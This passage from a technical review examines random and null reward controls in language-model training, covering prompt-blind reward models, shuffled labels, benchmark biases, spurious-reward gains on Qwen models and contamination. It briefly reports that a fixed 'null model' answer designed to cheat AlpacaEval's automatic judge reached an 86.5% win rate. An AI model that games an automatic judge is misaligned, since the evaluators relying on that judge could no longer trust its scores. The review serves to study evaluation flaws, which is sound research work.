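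A scorer can do well without the question for a better reason in mathematics, where a worked solution usually reveals most of the problem and an arithmetic error is visible without the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without selection, 66.5% when the reward model saw the question, and 66.1% when it didn't. The prompt-blind scorer therefore kept about 80% of a small gain. The model did use the question when it had one, since supplying a mismatched question, or changing the numbers in the right one, disturbed the scores more than removing the question.

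More recent models also use the prompt. In *RMGAP* (2026), each test has four answers in different styles and four prompts, each written to suit one of the answers. A prompt-blind scorer ranks the answers identically for every prompt, so it would be right 25% of the time when choosing among all four, or 50% on pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, averaged 70%. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) replaced every prompt with one generic instruction. The correlation between human ratings and models' average scores for each prompt's answers fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

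### Shuffled preference labels

Shuffling the preference labels removes the human judgement but keeps the answers. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $q$, and researchers reverse each label with probability $p$. The dataset will then favour A with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When a fraction $p$ of the labels is randomly reversed, the human preference disappears at $p = 0.5$ and keeps a fifth of its strength at $p = 0.4$. Accuracy can fall much less than preference strength, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. This makes partial shuffling a much weaker control than the loss of preference strength would imply. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's accuracy was 63.3%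 with the original labels and 57.0% with 40% of them randomly reversed, so it kept about half of its lead over chance.

Reversals that depended on length did more damage. At a 40% reversal rate, DPO fell to 52.0% and a variant designed to resist noise fell to 44.9%, worse than chance. Labels reversed this way still contain a pattern, so they are a wrong reward rather than a null one.

A model can still learn from a dataset with fully shuffled labels by imitating the good answers in it. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) deals with this by first training a shared starting model on all the answers in the preference pairs. Its DPO control then uses pairs of correct answers with a randomly chosen winner. For reinforcement learning, the paper recommends calculating the real scores and shuffling them among eligible answers to the same prompt. Unlike independent random numbers, shuffled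 scores keep the average, spread and ties of the real ones.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on human ratings from 0 to 4. In one version, they shuffled the average ratings across prompts but kept the rating differences between answers to the same prompt. They then used each model to select the best 30% of answers from a mixed pool. At the larger of two model sizes, answers chosen by the correctly trained model had ratings 0.11 points higher than those chosen by the shuffled version, with an advantage in all five seeds. A third version, trained without the averages, had the highest accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3% for the correct version) but also selected worse answers than the correct version, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for this task.

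### What reward-model benchmarks control for

*RewardBench* (2024) made the preferred answers similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter, so a scorer gains nothing by favouring long answers, though it may gain by favouring short ones. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found that correcting for length raised the RewardBench scores of nearly all 33 reward models it tested. This suggests that the models favoured length too much, but penalising length could raise scores on this benchmark even if they did not. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) judged RewardBench no longer useful for the strongest models, partly because the best ones scored above 95% and partly because GPT-4 had supplied some of the benchmark's labels, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

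*RM-Bench* (2024) balances style by pairing three versions of a better answer with three of a worse one, each set ranging from concise to elaborate, for nine pairs per test. A scorer that always prefers the more elaborate answer wins three pairs, loses three and ties three, for 50%. On the hard pairs, where the worse answer is more elaborate, it scores zero. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best model in early 2025 reached 70.1% overall but only 56.1% on the hard pairs.

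Other benchmarks still have unbalanced cues. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges comparing answers about an image were over 65% accurate on a benchmark where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%. Balancing length alone may not be enough. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a test of which description better captures the emotions in a video, and found that models could match the published scores without checking the descriptions against the video, even on pairs of equal length.

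### Win rates, length control and constant answers

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge answers to 805 prompts. Its length-controlled version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the abilities of the two models being compared, the difference in length between their answers and the difficulty of the instruction. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes, the benchmark then sets the length difference to zero and calculates the predicted win rate.

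Controlling for length can reverse a ranking. Mao, Xu and colleagues used different reward models to choose the best of four answers. An ordinary reward model had a higher raw win rate than a method called RRM (42.5% to 38.4%), but a lower one after length control (33.2% to 35.3%). If the extra length made some answers better, the correction also removes a real improvement. A simpler check is to compare only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this for its own training method, using pairs that differed by at most three tokens. The method still won 58%, 57% and 52% of comparisons in three settings, but with only 100 to 250 pairs in each, the 52% could easily be chance.

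Formatting may affect preference models more than length does. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one feature of an answer at a time and found that preference models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1%. A formatting-only reward would therefore be a useful addition to Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward.

Removing one cue can also make a chatbot rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with and without a penalty on length, using four seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which didn't happen without the penalty. The team also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show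 that it had removed a bias without creating another problem. They recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the answers a chatbot gives after optimisation, because tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether removing a bias created another problem.

The judge can also fail. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The researchers designed that answer to cheat the benchmark, so an ordinary fixed reply would probably do much worse, and the result doesn't mean RLHF chatbots win this way. But it shows that a high win rate, even after length control, isn't sufficient evidence of useful answers. Researchers could include a plain fixed reply and a chatbot trained only on length in the same comparison, and have people check a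 sample of the judge's decisions.

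## Language models trained on random rewards: the results on mathematics benchmarks

When a mathematics problem has one right answer, a short program called a verifier can check a language model's final answer against an answer key, so no reward model or judge is needed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier also supplies the training reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The name comes from a training recipe called Tülu 3, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. To run a null reward control, researchers only have to replace the verifier with a coin flip during training and use the verifier again for the final test.

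### How GRPO uses the rewards

GRPO, the usual algorithm for RLVR, judges each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. Suppose the verifier gives answer $i$ a reward of $r_i$, and the rewards in its group have a mean of $\bar r$ and a standard deviation of $s$. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, give the advantage of answer $i$ as

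$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight are right, the right answers have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73.

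Coin-flip rewards should give each answer an average advantage of zero, however good the answer is. With two answers in a group, there are four equally likely results. In two of them, the rewards are equal and both advantages are zero. In another, the first answer has an advantage of 1 and the second −1, and in the last these are reversed. The average is zero even for a model that is usually right, because most of the penalised answers would be correct, as would most of the rewarded ones.

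A single run can still drift far because each step pushes the model in an arbitrary direction. The gains and losses should cancel only over many runs. Even then they should cancel only roughly, because GRPO limits how far one update can change the model, and this limit, called clipping, can make the gains and losses unequal.

A coin flip is the midpoint of a scale that runs from a perfect verifier to an inverted one. Suppose a verifier rewards a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones. Right answers then earn $1-\rho^-$ on average and wrong ones $\rho^+$, a difference of

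$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, a fair coin has a $J$ of 0, and a verifier that reverses every mark has a $J$ of −1. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, the model learned nothing. A small amount of correct information was enough for most of the improvement, so a score close to the one with clean rewards is poor evidence that the training reward was accurate.

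### Large gains from coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with each of five rewards and kept everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows how much it gained in 300 training steps with each reward.

| Training reward | Answers that earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
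|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with something inside the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding 70%, 30% and 0.1% of answers at random. All three rates led to similar improvements, though at different speeds. When no answer earned a reward, the model did not change, as the formula predicts.

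Only the coin flip is a null reward. The format reward contains information about how to present an answer, but it did worse than the coin flip. The incorrect reward depends systematically on what the model writes, so it isn't null either. Shao and colleagues trained only on questions where the model's own majority vote was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched it. They suggest that many of these wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. The verifier also had to be able to read an answer before it could count as a match.

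The pattern was similar on AIME 2024, a harder contest with 30 questions, where correct rewards added 15.3 points and random ones 10.2. But on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear lead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### More answers in Python

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in more of its answers as training went on. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers in ordinary language 28.0% of the time. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code gradually rose to as much as 95.6%. With the incorrect and format rewards, it reached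 about 90% within 15 steps.

If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, the rise in code use from 65% to 95.6% of answers would have raised the overall score by 10 points, to about 59.5%. That is roughly half the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of code without any training, by making the model begin every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. This raised the score by 15 points, to 64.4%, so much of the gain from random rewards was available without teaching the model anything new.

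With correct rewards, by contrast, the share of answers containing code rose at first and then fell as the model became more accurate when answering in ordinary language.

### Llama and OLMo2

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Random, incorrect and format rewards nearly always failed to help Meta's Llama models and OLMo2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Both OLMo2 models improved significantly with correct rewards, and one also did with majority-vote rewards, but neither did with any other reward.

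These models had less to gain from writing code. OLMo2-7B never wrote code before the reward training. An instruction-tuned version wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 40% of those without. When the researchers made Llama3.1-8B-Instruct begin its answers with the sentence about Python, its score fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) trained three models with incorrect rewards and tested them on six benchmarks. Qwen3-8B improved substantially, as older Qwen models had, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B still scored low. The experiment did not test random rewards.

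### An unsuitable chat template

The size of a gain also depends on the starting score, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the usual way of testing Qwen's base models makes that score too low. Chatbots receive each question inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, but base models have not yet been trained to use it. When Wu and colleagues put MATH-500 questions into the official template, the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped sharply.

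Training with almost any reward can teach a model to handle the template, and the higher score then looks like progress in mathematics. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and concluded that much of the apparent gain only raised the model to the score it could already reach without the template. They thought this was only part of the explanation, because random and incorrect rewards still helped Qwen's base model and eventually harmed Llama.

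Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same weakness more widely when they compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised tests of the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under proper testing. The comparison was not always like for like, because some of the official figures came from prompts that included worked examples. Chandak and colleagues argue, however, that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat such a prompt.

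Reported starting scores for Qwen2.5-7B differ widely. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% on MATH-500, whereas the study of reversed rewards described by Gupta and Joshi started from 4.8%. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to its prompt that adding irrelevant filler text could raise its score considerably.

A null reward control avoids this error because it compares two trained models that have had the same opportunity to adapt to the template. If a new reward adds 25 points and a random one adds 21, the 4-point difference doesn't depend on the starting score.

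### Questions the model could finish from memory

MATH-500 has been on the internet for years, so its questions and answers may be in a model's training data. Wu and colleagues tested for this contamination by giving models only the beginning of each question and checking whether they could write the rest. In one example, given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question word for word with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?" and correctly answered 7. Given the same words, Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question about divisors.

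The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%.

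These results are hard to explain without contamination. Mathematical skill alone would not let a model predict how a question continues, and the same model failed completely on the newer benchmarks. The gains from random rewards were also large on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could partly recite, and mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which it could not.

The test shows that the model had memorised many of the questions, but not that random rewards raised its score by bringing out those memories. When given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, the model could not complete nearly half of them. Comparing the gain on those questions with the gain on the memorised ones would test the explanation more directly.

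### Freshly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues then tried random rewards on questions that no model could have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five calculation steps and tested it on another 300, and did the same with ten-step expressions.

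Many of the answers are long decimals, so the model would almost never have earned a reward for an exact match. For the correct reward, the team therefore gave partial credit. If the model's answer is $a$ and the right answer is $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,580 earns about 0.5. It loses the half of the credit that depends on absolute distance but almost none of the half that depends on relative distance.

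With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement. The small gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the model learning the answer format, faded on ten-step problems. Reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct followed a similar pattern, although even correct rewards didn't take it past the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

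In a null reward control, a good benchmark should give a low score for the null reward and a much higher score for the true reward, as happened here. Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if mathematical strength were the cause, random rewards should have helped on the new problems too.

The two benchmarks differ in more than contamination, which weakens the argument. Evaluating a long expression to several decimal places is a different skill from solving a competition problem, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The rewards also differed, since the correct reward gave partial credit while the random one was all or nothing.

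Random rewards can also help without contamination. Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic word problems and trained an OLMo-2 model taken from an early point in mid-training, the stage in which developers add more specialised data. The model can't have memorised the problems before this training because they didn't exist yet. Random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, and four of those runs ended at 59% or higher. Contamination may still account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

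### Runs that rise and runs that fall

In an online note from 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues questioned whether random rewards reliably help even Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. Two, RLOO and REBEL, are designed to follow the average direction in which the reward improves. RLOO, for example, compares each answer's reward with the mean of the others in its group, without clipping the update or dividing by the standard deviation. These two algorithms improved the model's performance with correct rewards but left it flat with random ones.

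GRPO and its predecessor PPO could both change a model's performance greatly when trained with random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. With GRPO, the model improved on one random seed and got worse on another. Oertell and colleagues therefore see random rewards as a test that an algorithm passes if it leaves the model's performance unchanged.

Their result is consistent with the gains that Shao and colleagues measured and Wu and colleagues reproduced, but it suggests that a gain of 21.4 points is one possible result rather than a fixed property of the model. A handful of seeds is too few to estimate the average gain. The wide spread among the eight runs by Mao and colleagues on a different model supports the same conclusion.

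The null score on a mathematics benchmark therefore depends on the algorithm, as it did in offline reinforcement learning. Using random rewards to look for contamination could fail with RLOO, because a model might show no gain even on a benchmark it had memorised. But an algorithm that does not raise scores under random rewards is better for comparing training rewards, because any improvement is then more likely to come from the reward.

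### Random rewards as a routine control

Developers have begun to include such runs when they release a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. Its Olmo 3 RL-Zero project applies RLVR directly to a base model, so that other researchers can study the method knowing what the model had already seen. The team removed training questions that overlapped with the earlier training data or the test questions, leaving 13,300 mathematics problems. It also used simple prompts, after finding that they worked much better than the standard templates on a base model.

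The team then trained the base model with random rewards and called this a "negative control experiment". Performance on every benchmark tested either fell or stayed flat apart from random fluctuations. With correct rewards, the same base model improved drastically on AIME 2024 and 2025 in the first few hundred steps. Ettinger and colleagues take the failure of random rewards to improve performance as evidence that they had removed the overlaps.

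The run shows that Olmo 3's gains with correct rewards depended on the information in those rewards. It is less convincing as a test for contamination. OLMo2 had also failed to benefit from random rewards on MATH-500, so the lack of improvement may be typical of this model family rather than a sign that its training data are clean. An improvement would have been ambiguous too, since Mao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards in an Olmo 3 model on newly generated problems. Because the training data are public, searching them for the test questions would be a more direct check.

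A control can also randomize only part of the reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained software engineering agents with a verifier and added a second reward based on comparing the agents' behavior across attempts. The control kept the verifier and replaced the second reward with random numbers in the same range.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of three attempts |
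|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Verifier plus random numbers | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| Verifier plus comparisons of failed attempts | 33.2% | 46.6% |

The random numbers did not help, so the 2.3-point advantage of the comparisons over the control can't be due simply to adding a second, varying reward. Matching the range was a good design choice, because GRPO could otherwise respond to the larger spread of rewards. The advantage is small, though, and it would take repeated runs to rule out chance.

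### Training signals tested on one model family

Many papers have proposed rewards that need few or no correct answers, and tested them mainly on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tested two of these methods on ten models from three families. One method, test-time reinforcement learning, rewards answers that agree with the model's own majority vote on the test questions. The other trains on a single example with a correct answer. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models, matching the gains from training on correct answers, but with few exceptions they did not improve Llama and OLMo2 models.

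A random-reward run on the same Qwen model would have given an earlier warning. A new reward that adds 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 sounds impressive, but in the experiment by Shao and colleagues it would have lost to a coin flip. Their majority-vote reward did better. Measured from the untrained model, it achieved 93% of the gain from correct answers. Its null-adjusted share, which starts from the random-reward score instead, is

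$$S = \frac{27.1 - 21.4}{29.1 - 21.4} = 0.74$$

The share has a standard error of about 0.3, assuming that the errors in the scores are independent and come only from having 500 questions. Differences between training runs would increase it. The benchmark is too imprecise to show whether majority votes are nearly as good as correct answers or only about half as good.

The ICML 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random or otherwise uninformative rewards as controls. Testing a second family shows whether a method works beyond Qwen, and a random reward shows whether the gain on a given model depended on the method. Testing on newer questions also helps. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did significantly worse on newer benchmarks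 such as AIME 2025, a pattern it compares to overfitting on test questions.

Researchers can't reuse a null score from another paper, even one measured on a closely related model. Mao and colleagues ran the same random-reward training on twelve versions of one OLMo-2 model, saved at different points during mid-training. The average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

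## Why random rewards can raise a language model's score: the explanations tested

In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score even though such rewards favour no particular answer. Mao and colleagues prove that the average gradient from these rewards is zero before clipping and the optimiser's adjustments, so the model should drift without improving. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis that predicts such drift. In code-generation experiments that tested it, models learned nothing when the verifier's errors cancelled out its signal.

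A push that averages zero can still change behaviour in a consistent direction. Let $f$ be a smooth measure of the model's behaviour, $\theta$ its weights, $g$ the random push, $C$ the covariance of $g$ (how large the pushes tend to be in each direction) and $\eta$ the learning rate. For one small step,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta+\eta g)-f(\theta)\big] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,C\big)$$

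where $\nabla^2 f$ describes how $f$ curves. If the weights are at a low point of $f$, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, a push in any direction raises $f$. At a high point, every push lowers it. An explanation therefore has to identify either a hidden bias in the updates or a reason why undirected changes help some models.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suspected a bias from clipping, GRPO's limit on each update. Once a rewarded token's probability has grown by a fraction $\varepsilon$, usually 20%, the objective gives no further credit for raising it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write the limit as

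$$\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \le \varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{old}}$$

so a token that is already likely can gain more.

Suppose only two tokens can come next, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A random reward can raise the likely token by 16 points, to 96%, before it reaches the cap, but can raise the unlikely token by only 4 points, to 24%. If the update always reached the cap, the likely token would go from 80% to either 96% or 76%, an average of 86%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, such as writing Python. The example leaves out GRPO's matching limit on decreases, which would let a penalised likely token fall by up to 16 points and could cancel the effect.

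If clipping caused the gains, they should disappear without it. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. The score on MATH-500 often rose without clipping, and some runs with clipping declined. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Tightening the clipping cap to 15% or 10% made little difference. Some of those runs failed, and the successful ones still ended at about 70%.

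The team also compared the size of the unclipped training signal $N$, summed over the tokens of an answer, with the amount $K$ by which clipping changes it. For settings like those in the experiment,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|N|}{\mathbb{E}|K|} \gtrsim 17$$

Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping is too weak to act as a learning signal. However, the bound compares only sizes, not signs. Under random rewards, $N$ is positive about as often as it is negative, so it mostly cancels over many steps, whereas a steady bias would add up. The total of $N$ grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a bias 17 times smaller could catch up after about 300 steps.

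The runs without clipping are therefore better evidence than the bound. Mao and colleagues report 55 more runs in which clipping never took effect. Fifteen of these used random rewards and groups of four answers, and five of those 15 gained more than 10 points.

Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards left the model's score flat under RLOO, which doesn't clip. This seems to favour the clipping account, but RLOO differs from GRPO in other ways too. Chen and colleagues also point out that Oertell's team used a fifth of the learning rate and half the batch size that Shao and colleagues used, which makes the results hard to compare.

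### Lower entropy

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clipping consistently lowered the model's entropy, making its answers more predictable. That could raise a score without any new knowledge. If a model gets a question right in 60% of its attempts, always giving its most common answer would raise this to 100%. Other researchers have reported gains from training models directly to lower their entropy, without an answer key.

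Yet entropy rose in the runs without clipping, and many of those runs improved as well. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, the direction depends on how lopsided the model's choices are. For two options with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, the expected change in entropy without clipping has the opposite sign to

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Entropy falls at $\beta = 0.5$, where $\Phi$ is 1, and rises at $\beta = 0.9$, where $\Phi$ is −0.76. It switches from falling to rising when one option has a probability of about 82%. The team estimated the equivalent of $\Phi$ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions and found it negative on 358 of them, which fits the rise in entropy.

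Lower entropy didn't guarantee a higher score either. When Chen and colleagues switched to harder training questions from past AIME contests, clipping still lowered the entropy, but the score fluctuated with little improvement. A model that usually gets a question wrong may become more consistent in its mistakes.

### Recall of memorised answers

Wu and colleagues attributed the gains to contamination, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite many MATH-500 questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* investigates the mechanism inside that model. The hypothesis is that training on a reward unrelated to good reasoning switches the model from working out answers to retrieving stored ones.

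The first test used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the questions and answers together rose. The model was getting better at predicting the answers even as its general ability to predict the text got worse. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

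The researchers then restored the original weights in a few layers of the trained model, but only in the feed-forward parts, which earlier work had linked to stored facts. On MATH-500 questions that they classed as leaked, restoring layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy from 98% to 86%, and restoring layers 21 and 22 cut it by 6 points. On the newer LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers they restored. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

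In another test, they damped selected neurons in layer 19 whenever a probe flagged a question as likely to trigger recall. The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had answered wrongly before training and correctly after it, and none of the questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Damping made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again.

These tests show that the middle layers contribute to the gain, but they are weaker evidence that the layers do so through recall. A question counted as "leaked" whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which better formatting could also explain. In the test that restored layers, the untrained model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, so it could already answer many of them at least some of the time.

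The MinervaMath results raise a further doubt. Restoring layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy from 88% to 72%, a larger drop than on MATH-500, even though the model could complete almost no MinervaMath questions from memory in Wu and colleagues' test. The perplexity results also come from training with incorrect rewards, which are not null rewards. The paper limits its claim to the Qwen2.5 family, where a smaller model showed a similar pattern.

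### Stronger models and misplaced rewards

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. When a coin flip decides the reward, some wrong answers are rewarded and some right ones are not. A model that is usually right gives few wrong answers, so few are rewarded by accident.

To make this exact, suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and add up the results for the right answers. With correct rewards, the total is $n(1-n/G)$. Chen and colleagues call the shortfall from this total under random rewards the damage, and show that

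$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{damage}) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 when eight are right, 3 when twelve are right and 1.75 when fourteen are right. This fits the team's observation that scores fluctuate less in models near 70% accuracy than in models near 50%.

But the formula is symmetric, so the expected damage is the same for a model with 4 right answers out of 16 as for one with 12. Chen and colleagues reply that, once a model is right more than half the time, accidental rewards for wrong answers account for a shrinking share of the damage.

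A more serious problem is that the expected damage equals the total that correct rewards would have given. Random rewards therefore give the right answers an average push of zero, however accurate the model is. The account can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

The supporting experiments used models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama trained on answers written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training became unstable at around step 150. With clipping, it improved without becoming unstable. QwQ-32B also improved, even on the harder AIME training questions. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although it too may have seen the test questions.

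Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that contamination can't be the only cause, but two problems weaken that evidence. They write in the main text that the models behind R1-Distill-Llama-8B show contamination on MATH-500, but in the appendix they describe the Llama family as uncontaminated. QwQ-32B comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, as do the models already suspected of contamination.

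### The same answers and rewards for two models

Mao and colleagues separated the effect of a model's answers from the effect of how it responds to training. They used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of an OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pre-training and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 newly generated arithmetic questions. The team then trained each checkpoint separately on each set of answers, using the same coin-flip rewards and no clipping, and repeated the whole procedure 16 times. The table gives the average gain in points.

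| Source of the answers | Earlier checkpoint (started at 2.5%) | Later checkpoint (started at 13.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Within each row, the two checkpoints learned from the same accidental rewards for wrong answers, so the misalignment account can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more. It could still help explain the difference between the rows. The account also concerns models that train on their own fresh answers, which this experiment did not test.

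The evidence for the difference is moderate. When both checkpoints learned from the later checkpoint's answers, their average gains differed by 10.7 points (95% interval 3.3 to 19.0). When both learned from the earlier checkpoint's answers, the gap was 3.9 points and the interval included zero. Only one of the six planned statistical tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the later checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction, when both learned from the earlier checkpoint's answers.

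The starting scores also depend on how the answers are marked. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another, and the marking program could pick up a number from the invented one. When Mao and colleagues marked only the text before the invented question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. Training on their own recorded answers then lowered the earlier checkpoint's score to 28.8% and raised the later one's to 39.3%. On this scoring, which the team had not validated, the stronger model got worse and the weaker one improved, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues' account would suggest.

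### What the training questions contribute

The training questions matter too, even when the rewards carry no information. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that likely answers appear more often and so collect more accidental rewards. This could reinforce right answers that the model already tends to give to mathematics questions, but training on a broad mixture of questions would reinforce all sorts of behaviour and make the model worse.

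Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics questions or 10,000 general chat prompts. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, the model improved after training on the mathematics questions, but after training on the chat prompts it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. The two sets differed in size as well as subject. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete for GRPO, because likely answers receive not only more accidental rewards but also more accidental penalties.

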